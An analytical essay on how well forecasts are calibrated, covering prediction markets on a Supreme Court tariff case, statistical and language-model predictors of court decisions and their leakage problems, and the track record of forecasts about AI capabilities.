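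The biggest legal prediction market up to March 2026 was on *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The case was about whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate imports in an emergency, allowed President Donald Trump to impose sweeping tariffs. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets, opened trading on the case on September 2, 2025, and traders bet more than $10 million on it.

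For two months, Polymarket's price implied a 40% to 50% chance of a government win, while Kalshi's dipped into the 30s. The price hardly moved when the two sides filed their briefs. On the morning of the argument, November 5, it stood at about 40%. It began to fall as soon as the government's lawyer started speaking and reached 18% before the challengers' lawyer spoke. After the argument it settled at around 25%. It rose to the mid-30s early in 2026, as the wait for a ruling continued, and then fell again. In February 2026 the Court ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

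| When | Chance of a government win | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Morning of the argument | About 40% | 0.16 |
| Low point during the argument | 18% | 0.03 |
| After the argument | About 25% | 0.06 |
| High point in early 2026 | About 35% | 0.12 |

All four prices were on the right side of 50%, and the argument brought the forecast closer to the result. One case can't show that the market was well calibrated, though some commentators took the ruling as a sign that it was. If the government had a 25% chance of winning, it would lose three times in four, and if it had a 40% chance, three times in five. Its defeat is therefore only 1.25 times as likely on the first assumption as on the second, which barely helps in deciding which price was better. By the Brier score for this one case, a reckless forecast of 0% would have beaten all four prices, and the low of 18% scores better than the 25%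 that traders settled on after hearing both sides.

The prices before and after the argument could both have been calibrated, even though they differ. For example, the market might give the government a 40% chance in each of 100 cases before the argument. In 60 of them the argument goes badly for the government and the price falls to 25%, and in the other 40 it goes well and the price rises to 62.5%. If the government wins 15 of the first group and 25 of the second, both sets of prices match the results exactly. The later prices are more useful because they discriminate better between wins and losses.

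The fall in price doesn't show why traders changed their minds. The government's lawyer may have argued badly, or the justices' questions may have revealed opinions they already held.

### What a test of legal markets would need

Properly testing whether legal markets are calibrated would take many contracts. If a calibrated market priced 100 independent contracts at 25%, anywhere from 17 to 33 of the events could easily occur. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 25% from one of 35% would take roughly 150 such contracts, and only some of the Supreme Court's 60 or so cases a term would have a price near 25%.

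Dozens of legal markets existed by early 2026, but several were on closely related questions, such as whether Trump would impose new tariffs or refund the old ones. Those results aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases. Researchers would also have to choose in advance when to record each price. A market that is accurate the day before a ruling may be of little use to a company that has to plan six months earlier.

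Prices can also depart from what traders believe. In a market with few participants, one wealthy trader can move the price, at least until others see a profit in correcting it. An importer who would suffer if the tariffs stayed in place might buy contracts that pay out if the government wins, as insurance, even at a price that seemed too high. A contract also has to pay out on a "yes" or a "no", while the Court can split a case into several parts, send it back on procedural grounds or dismiss it without deciding anything. The price then partly reflects how traders think the market's operator will apply the rules.

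These problems are worse for ordinary litigation. The tariff case attracted $10 million because it affected the whole economy and anyone could read the briefs and listen to the argument. A typical contract dispute has few informed observers other than the lawyers and their clients. A firm could still pool several lawyers' estimates, but strangers would be unlikely to bet on the outcome.

Forecasting competitions can collect probabilities without anyone risking money. For the term that began in October 2025, *The Economist* and the forecasting site Good Judgment Open invited the public to compete with large language models. According to its announcement, the *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* would cover some of the term's most consequential cases and close on July 1, 2026. Such a contest has the advantage that people and machines face the same questions, which the experts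 of 2002 and the crowd of 2024 did not. But several cases from one term are too few to distinguish a well-calibrated forecaster from a lucky one.

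## Statistical models and language models as predictors of court decisions

The best computer models now predict Supreme Court decisions about as accurately as the FantasySCOTUS crowd, but they beat the rule of always predicting a reversal by only a handful of cases. Studies of models for other courts often report impressive results, but many of these models use text that judges wrote after deciding the case, which can reveal the outcome.

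### Training on old cases and testing on later ones

Like the 2002 model, later models learn from decided cases. A computer searches for the combination of features, such as the area of law, that best reproduces the recorded outcomes. With enough features, it can reproduce them almost perfectly by picking up coincidences, such as every petitioner from Ohio having won. These coincidences don't help predict new cases, so researchers have to test the model on cases it wasn't trained on.

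Stiglitz explains that drawing test cases at random from the same years as the training cases overstates how well a model forecasts, because cases in the same Supreme Court term are affected by the same public mood, president and relations among the justices. If a newly appointed justice turns out to favour criminal defendants, a random split puts some of that justice's votes in the training set, and the model can use the tendency to "predict" other cases from the same term. A forecaster at the start of the term would not know about it.

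Kaufman and colleagues split cases randomly between training and test sets, so their 74% accuracy may be too high. A fairer test is to train the model on earlier terms and have it predict a later one.

In 2017, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman tested a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on decisions from 1816 to 2015. For each term, they trained the model only on earlier terms. According to Stiglitz, it predicted about 70% of cases and 72% of votes correctly.

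Even this model had information that a forecaster would lack, because its features included when the Court issued its decision. A divided Court may take longer to decide, so the date can help predict the result. Stiglitz retrained the model on cases since 1946 and tested it on October Term 2024. It got 75% of cases right with all its features. With only the features available at oral argument, it got 73% right, the same as always predicting "reverse".

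### A language model trained on fourteen terms

In April 2026 Stiglitz published results for a new model that uses much more information about each case. Stiglitz fine-tuned (trained further) the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, on the Court's decisions from the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term.

Stiglitz collected the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript for each case. Other language models extracted features from these documents, such as what was legally at stake, and the transcripts supplied details such as how often each justice questioned each side. The fine-tuned model used this information to estimate the probability that each justice would vote to reverse.

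Turning the nine justices' individual probabilities into a forecast for the case requires an assumption about how strongly their votes are correlated. If each justice has a 60% chance of voting to reverse, a majority will reverse 73% of the time if they decide independently, but only 60% of the time if all nine always vote the same way. Stiglitz simulated each case 10,000 times, allowing for some correlation between votes, and counted how often the Court reversed.

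| Forecaster, October Term 2024 | Justices' votes correct | Case outcomes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | about 80% | 76% |
| Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's model, retrained | 68% | 75% |
| The same model, using only what was known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| The 2002 model, simplified and retrained | 68% | 72% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The new model predicted case outcomes most accurately, while the crowd was best at predicting votes. But the crowd could wait until just before the ruling to make its predictions, whereas the model's predictions were fixed when the argument ended.

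The model's Brier score for votes was 0.17. In the 2024 term, 328 of the 501 votes were to reverse, so giving every vote a 65% chance of being a reversal would have scored 0.226. The model's error was about a quarter lower. Stiglitz instead compares the model's score with 0.35, the score for predicting reversal with complete certainty every time, a weaker baseline that makes the model appear to halve the error. For case outcomes, the model scored 0.16, against about 0.20 for always stating the base rate, an improvement of a little under a fifth.

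The test included only 56 cases, so the 82% accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points. The model's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%, even if later terms resemble this one.

We calculate from the published results that the model got 46 cases right, five more than the 41 for always predicting "reverse". It predicted "affirm" only nine times and was right in seven. If its "affirm" predictions were right only half the time in the long run, it would gain nothing over always predicting "reverse", but it would still do this well in about 9% of terms. However, the Court affirmed in only 15 of the 56 cases, and nine cases picked at random would include seven or more affirmances less than once in a thousand tries. The model's "affirm" predictions were evidently better than chance at picking out likely affirmances, but one term is too little evidence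 that it would regularly beat always predicting "reverse".

The model's lead over the crowd is even less secure. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025) gives the crowd's accuracy as 76.36% of 55 cases, or 42 cases. In the 54 cases that Stiglitz breaks down by vote margin, the model got 44 right and the crowd 42. Even if the model and the crowd disagreed about only two cases, one of them would get both right half the time by chance. Stiglitz's text also lists five unanimous affirmances that the model got wrong, while the breakdown implies only three errors in 9–0 cases, a discrepancy about as large as the model's lead. The crowd got 83% of cases right in the previous term, so its accuracy can change between terms by more than its six-point gap with the model.

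### Is the model calibrated?

Stiglitz reports an expected calibration error of 0.058 for votes, or about six percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.04 on 501 independent votes spread evenly over ten bins, because chance affects how many votes in each bin are for reversal. The model's result is therefore close to what good calibration would produce. But predicting 65% for every vote would have scored almost zero.

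There are too few cases to measure case-level calibration well. With three bins instead of ten, Stiglitz found a calibration error of 0.09. The model's probabilities of reversal were concentrated a little above 50%. If most were near 60%, an accuracy of 82% would be surprisingly high for a calibrated model. The model may have been underconfident, or its high accuracy that term may have been due to luck.

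Most of the model's errors came from predicting reversal too often. It missed eight of the 15 affirmances. Stiglitz suggests that it relies on the Court's general tendency to reverse when it has little evidence about a particular case, which is a sensible strategy. The experts in 2002 made the opposite error, predicting "affirm" too often.

The model did best in cases that divided the justices along familiar lines. It got eight of the nine 6–3 decisions right but only six of the ten 7–2 decisions. It also correctly predicted 90% of the decisions issued in June, when the Court usually releases its most controversial rulings, so important and bitterly contested cases are not always hard to predict.

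Data from oral argument improved the model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor, but made almost no difference for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. What the justices say at argument can mislead human observers too. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) gives the example of *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about warrants that let police obtain location data on phones near a crime scene. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to permit them. The Court then ruled 6–3 that acquiring Okello Chatrie's location records was a search, a result one account called "somewhat surprising".

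Testing on a later term prevents many kinds of leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches a model that is supposed to predict it. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the test term began, so it could not have learned the rulings in its original training. The language models that extracted the features may have been trained on news about the rulings, however, and their descriptions of a case could then contain hints about how it ended. Stiglitz has since begun posting predictions for the 2025 term before the Court rules, which removes this risk.

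### Asking a general-purpose language model

Anyone can ask a chatbot how the Court will rule, without the data and technical skill that fine-tuning requires. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four leading models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every argued case of October Term 2025. All four were released before the Court decided these cases, so their original training could not have included the rulings.

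The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures exaggerated their ability. Much of their accuracy on individual votes reflected the justices' usual voting patterns rather than analysis of the case. For example, suppose a model predicts that the six conservative justices will outvote the three liberals, but all nine vote for the side it expected to win. The model correctly predicts the winner and 67% of the votes, even though it is badly wrong about how controversial the case was.

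The four models systematically predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds. This looks like base-rate neglect. In Stiglitz's breakdown of the 2024 term, 23 of the 54 decisions were 9–0 and only nine were 6–3. The models' training data may have included far more news and commentary about divided cases than about unanimous ones, though Stillwell and Harrington's results don't establish that as the cause.

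Amit Haim and colleagues also tested general-purpose models, on the 2023 term. According to Stiglitz, the models got between 76% and 82% of cases right, below the crowd's 83%. The best of them matched Stiglitz's fine-tuned model, though on a different term, so fine-tuning may not have been necessary to reach that accuracy.

The results for past terms need an extra check, because a language model may reproduce a ruling from its training data instead of predicting it, a problem researchers call contamination. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, illustrate it with programming problems from the competition website Codeforces. GPT-4 could solve most of the problems published before its training data ended in September 2021, but not the later ones. A sudden drop like this strongly suggests memorisation, but memorisation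 is possible even without one, because developers may have trained the model further on newer material.

Researchers could apply the same test to court cases by comparing a model's accuracy on rulings issued before and after its training data ended. The safest method is still to record the predictions before the Court rules.

Asking several language models may not help much either, because they tend to give the same answers. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three older models on cases that had divided the judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 matched the court's decision slightly more than half the time, and Gemini 1.5 did worse. The models' answers matched one another more often than they matched the court's, perhaps because their developers used similar legal texts and training methods.

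### When the text gives away the answer

A more basic problem with many studies of other courts is that they predict the result from the judgment itself, with the section announcing the result removed. Researchers tend to do this because the documents lawyers would use to make a forecast before the ruling, such as claim forms and evidence, are rarely public. A judge who has already decided a case may choose and describe the facts in a way that supports the decision, so the remaining text can still reveal who won.

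In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues used this type of text to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation of particular articles of the human rights convention. Masha Medvedeva and colleagues later compared summaries from that court's judgments with documents written before them. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models did worse with the earlier documents. That fits the leakage explanation, but the earlier documents may also have lacked facts that came out later and legitimately mattered to the decision. In a 2023 review, Medvedeva and Pauline McBride argued that relatively few studies of "judgment prediction" predict future judgments.

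Watson and colleagues tried to measure the leakage directly, using 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Given a short summary of the facts and a description of the claim, their models predicted whether the claimant would win, lose or get some other result. A language model had written the summaries from the tribunal's judgments, with instructions to leave out the outcome. Even so, legal experts found signs of the outcome in about a quarter of the 1,128 test claims. Nearly all the models did better on those claims than on the others.

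Watson and colleagues then had a language model check 5,000 three-word phrases that their best model used for any that might reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". It flagged 200. They measured performance by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each type of outcome, this score combines the share of the model's predictions of that type that were right with the share of actual instances that the model found. It then averages the results across the types.

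| Predictions of tribunal claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Model trained and tested with all 5,000 phrases | 0.623 |
| Same model, with the 200 flagged phrases removed from the test | 0.609 |
| New model, trained without the 200 phrases | 0.616 |
| New model, trained on only the 200 phrases | 0.561 |
| Law PhD students | about 0.51 |

A model given only 200 suspicious phrases did better than employment law specialists who had read the whole summary. High accuracy on this type of test therefore doesn't prove that a model can forecast. But removing the phrases made very little difference, and Watson and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can also find genuine evidence about the outcome.

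That second conclusion depends on how well the 200 phrases capture the leakage. When a law professor classified a sample of 30 phrases, the professor and the language model agreed on only 53%, barely better than chance. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", might describe the worker's complaint, which a lawyer would know from the start. The list may also have missed subtler signs. Even with the listed phrases removed, the summaries were still based on what a judge wrote after reaching a decision, so some of the model's remaining accuracy may not be foresight.

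In an earlier study of the same tribunal, by contrast, human experts predicted outcomes better than the models did. Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024), in *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, asked two PhD candidates in law to predict the outcomes of 1,371 cases from similar summaries. They were right 69% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the best model, which the researchers had trained on almost 12,000 of the tribunal's cases. GPT-4 was right about 54% of the time, and always predicting that the claimant would lose would have been right 45% of the time.

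The earlier study tested predictions of the outcome of a whole case, while the later one tested predictions for each claim separately, and they used different measures. By macro-F1, the candidates in the earlier study would have scored about 0.48 and the best model with published details about 0.44, which makes their lead much narrower. So it is hard to tell from these studies whether people or models are better at the task.

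The candidates were at least good at recognising difficult cases. When they marked a prediction as low-confidence, they were right only 48% of the time. Unlike the American litigators, whose confidence was a poor predictor of their results, the candidates had no client and no stake in the outcome. They also had the judge's version of the facts, which may have made the easy cases easier to recognise.

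### Ordinary lawsuits

The best evidence on trial courts avoids most of these problems. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. At each point in a case, they predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using the documents that the parties and the court had filed so far. They excluded the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. They trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%.

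The model made a new forecast with every filing, and 61% of its forecasts were right. Always predicting a settlement, the most common outcome in the test, would have been right 45% of the time. The most useful features were the results of similar cases that had ended before the new one began, so the model relied heavily on base rates for groups of cases narrower than a whole area of law.

When the model gave the plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, the plaintiff won 97% of the time, and when it gave more than a 90% chance of a loss, the plaintiff lost 95% of the time. By comparison, 70% of the litigators who put their chances between 86% and 100% reached their goals.

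Lera and colleagues draw a similar contrast between their model and lawyers, but the comparison isn't fair. The lawyers were predicting cases that they expected to go to trial. The model's sample also included routine claims that a defendant may never have contested, and the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90% at only about one filing in twenty. Some of those forecasts may have come after a judge had already ruled on a major part of the case. The lawyers also had to predict whether they would reach a goal they had set themselves, which is harder than predicting which side will win. None of these studies collected probabilities from both practising litigators and a model on the same pending cases.

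Some plaintiffs counted as having lost may also have received a payment. When the parties settle privately, the court record may show only that the plaintiff dropped the case, and Lera and colleagues count this as a loss. The difference between losing and settling is crucial for a client deciding whether to accept an offer.

The model's accuracy also fell, to 54%, when it was trained on cases from some states and tested on cases from others. Good accuracy in one place is therefore an imperfect guide to accuracy elsewhere, even within the same country and on the same type of question.

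More information helped mainly with cases that were fairly predictable. A simpler model, which used only basic facts such as the area of law, the types of parties and the stage of the case, was right 58% of the time, three percentage points less than the full model. The two models rarely disagreed on the most predictable cases, but when they did, the full model was right 90% of the time and the simpler one 2%. They disagreed on almost half of the least predictable cases and were right about equally often.

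When Lera and colleagues compared cases of similar length, forecasts did not become more certain as documents accumulated. Perhaps the law doesn't settle the hardest cases in advance, so no amount of evidence would make them predictable. The information that matters may also be missing from the court record. A litigator who knows that a key witness is unreliable, or that the client is running out of money, could make a better forecast than the model.

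## The record of forecasts about AI capabilities

People who forecast AI test scores in 2021 and 2022 mostly guessed far too low. Those who forecast 2025 came close on average, and by the spring of 2026 some forecasts for that year already looked too low. But one advance in language models can raise the scores on many tests at once, so these errors are weaker evidence about calibration than the same number of independent errors would be.

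### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). The experts typically worked on long-term risks at universities, research laboratories or think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate, after which everyone forecast individually again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The Supreme Court experts of 2002, by contrast, had to predict without conferring.

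Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy. Four of these questions concern what AI can do. Three are about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

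| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. For an earlier contest in 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters greatly underestimated progress both in that contest and in a follow-up for 2023, but that machine learning experts underestimated it even more.

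The experts in the 2022 tournament may have forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters partly because they expected faster technological progress in general. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual figure was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts forecast faster progress on all six AI and climate questions, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, though the AI and climate experts were not necessarily the same people. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting within their own fields were about equally accurate.

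### Several misses with one cause

A forecaster can be biased, guessing slightly too low every time, and still be well calibrated if the ranges given are wide enough to contain the truth as often as they should. Calibration can also be poor without bias, when a forecaster is too high as often as too low but far too sure each time. A single surprise doesn't show either bias or poor calibration, because someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen.

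How strongly the four AI results in the tournament suggest poor calibration depends on how correlated the questions were. If the percentages in the table are the chances that people gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred, all four outcomes were in roughly the top fifth of the superforecasters' expectations. A calibrated forecaster should see an outcome in that range one time in five. All four would land there about once in 600 tournaments if the questions were independent, but in one tournament out of five if the outcomes always rose and fell together.

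The real figure is somewhere in between, and probably well away from the independent case. Three of the four questions were about language models answering written test questions, and Epoch AI notes that scores on different AI tests are strongly correlated, perhaps because they depend on the same underlying ability. A standard formula converts n correlated questions into an equivalent number of independent ones:

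n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between the errors on any two questions. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.8, so ten misses would provide about as much evidence as two independent misses. With a correlation of 1, they would provide only as much as one. Adding forecasters doesn't help, because they would all be predicting the same outcomes.

Steinhardt's contests and the tournament all collected their forecasts in 2021 and 2022, so their forecasters may all have missed the same acceleration. Forecasting errors from different years would be better evidence than errors on different tests from the same period.

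Forecasters also overestimate technology on some kinds of questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, where the probabilities generally matched how often the events happened. A Hebrew account of the research, *Research from Tel Aviv University* (Blizovsky, 2026), adds that the probabilities were too high for technology and military conflict and too low for elections. Many such questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline. Forecasters could easily expect product launches too early even if they expect high test scores too late.

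### Forecasts for 2025

The most useful data on calibration come from a public survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that the survey drew 421 respondents between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

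Respondents forecast five test scores, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
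|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of the three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
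| Public concern about technology | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Across the seven questions, 77% of the ranges contained the result, close to the 80% expected of a calibrated group. That is far better than people usually do with questions like the length of the Nile. However, only about a third of the respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones. The share for OSWorld may also be too high, because Epoch AI later raised the score from 66.3% to 72.6%. The 906 ranges were also tested against only seven results, so if revenue had grown as expected and Cybench scores had risen more slowly, the same people would have looked underconfident.

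The median forecasts show no clear bias either. Five of the seven results were above the median, but if each result were equally likely to fall above or below it, at least five would be above it 23% of the time.

The almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among respondents who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey had also guessed too high, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. Even 75% had seemed reasonable, because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level.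 The researcher now thinks that the sudden jump influenced the forecast too much.

The survey also included yes-or-no questions about how dangerous OpenAI would rate its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behaviour, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. Many respondents had doubted that models would give meaningful help to people with only basic scientific training, and Epoch AI says that superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake in another study. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category.

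The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, from August 2024. But even someone who started from the correct $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19 billion, which was too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made similar errors. Cotra reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the forecasts were somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for revenue, the reverse of what people usually expect from AI enthusiasts.

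Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters have predicted technical progress better than its political and social effects. The main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves, then agents, but his political and cultural predictions were mostly wrong. Test scores are also easier to forecast because anyone can extrapolate from past scores.

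### Extending the trend

The simple rule "always reverse" was hard to beat in forecasting court decisions. Two rules were similarly hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, one predicting no change and the other continuing each current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favour such rules. The comparison covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that the rules did better on AI.

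The trend that AI forecasters use most is the growth of METR's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every d months, then t months from now it will be

current horizon × 2^(t/d)

In January 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about five hours with 50% success. This task length had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra's review of a forecast made that month. The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and chose a median of 24 hours, but decided within about a month that this was too low.

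Small differences in the doubling time change the forecast a great deal. Five hours grows to 16 after a year if it doubles every seven months, and to 40 if it doubles every four. Recent data fit the faster pace better but cover fewer models, so the forecaster still has to decide how much of the older data to use.

Measurements of past AI progress can also be revised. METR updated its measurements in early 2026, and the new version showed a steeper trend. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed AI scenarios, gave this as one reason for revising its forecasts. It also wrote that AI coding had progressed faster than it expected over the previous three to five months.

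Nobody knows how long a time horizon AI needs before it can automate programming, so even a perfect forecast of the horizon wouldn't give the date. Kokotajlo, who works at the project, had thought models would need an 80% horizon of three years. After seeing what one new model could do, he reduced this to one year. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that change alone brings the date forward by about 11 months.

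By August the project's forecasters preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", roughly how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it, instead of time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They subtract 1 from the uplift, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extrapolate until it reaches the level they associate with full automation. An uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three. They think the required level is much less uncertain for uplift than for time horizons. The change may be an improvement, but it makes the method harder to score, because the forecasters have changed both the endpoint and the measure of progress within a year. A model of the Supreme Court, by contrast, predicts "affirm" or "reverse" every term.

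### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. They answer new questions about once a month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Some of the questions have distant deadlines, which makes those forecasts hard to score.

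LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which 277 experts answered in August and September 2025, included a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040.

This 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 if success comes at any time before the deadline. But experts who spread their 60% evenly over the period would give only about a 5% chance of success in the first 15 months, and less if they expected AI to become more capable over the years. Scoring only the stated probability therefore does not measure how surprising an early success is.

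The panel forecast that METR's 80% time horizon would reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. This almost exactly matches the long-run trend, since doubling every seven months from the hour and a half at the start of the survey gives 3.4 hours. Both soon looked too slow, because a new model came close to that figure before the survey closed. However, one exceptional model can be ahead of a trend that later catches up with it.

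For the longer term, the same experts predicted a sharp slowdown. They gave an even chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, whereas the long-run trend would reach that point in 2027. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. This is a good test of judgment against extrapolation, because the experts' date is three years later than the trend's and the outcome should be clear soon.

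The panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence will take much longer to check. In the June 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that most panelists come to agree this century that it exists. The experts gave a 75% chance of it happening by 2065 on that assumption. They gave the assumption an 80% chance of being true, so their overall probability for 2065 is about 60%.

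The AI Digest respondents expected a more demanding milestone two decades earlier, around 2030. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project says that their good record of forecasting test scores would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for it. But respondents who expected the milestone after 2030 forecast the test scores just as well. Their average forecasting score was slightly higher, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). So a year of accurate short-term forecasts did not help to decide between the earlier and later dates.

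### What a revision shows

The June report also includes the panel's first repeated question, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists used a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, about where the experts had started.

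Calibrated forecasters revise their probabilities when they learn something, as the traders did when they lowered the government's chances during the tariff argument, so upward revisions don't by themselves show that the first forecasts were too low. But calibrated forecasters can't expect to revise upwards. Someone who is 40% sure today and expects to be 50% sure next year should say 50% now. A long series of revisions in the same direction would therefore suggest that people were reacting too slowly to the evidence. LEAP has only two measurements so far. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times had also seen much of the same news, so their revisions are not 264 separate pieces of evidence.

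A forecaster can move their median date for general AI back every year without having made a mistake. Suppose someone thinks that general AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year. Their median date is about 23 years away. If general AI hasn't arrived a year later, the median will still be about 23 years away, so the date moves back by a year while the annual probability stays at 3%. When a group keeps its median date fixed or moves it closer, its members have come to expect faster progress than they did before.

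None of this shows whether the latest forecast is right. People can overcorrect after a surprise, as respondents did on FrontierMath after o3.

### Language models as forecasters

The best language models now forecast ordinary short-term questions about as accurately as the best people. The main comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. By design, half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

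In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would appear 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The figures were about 15% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A high p-value doesn't prove equality, since a test with too few questions would also fail to find a difference.

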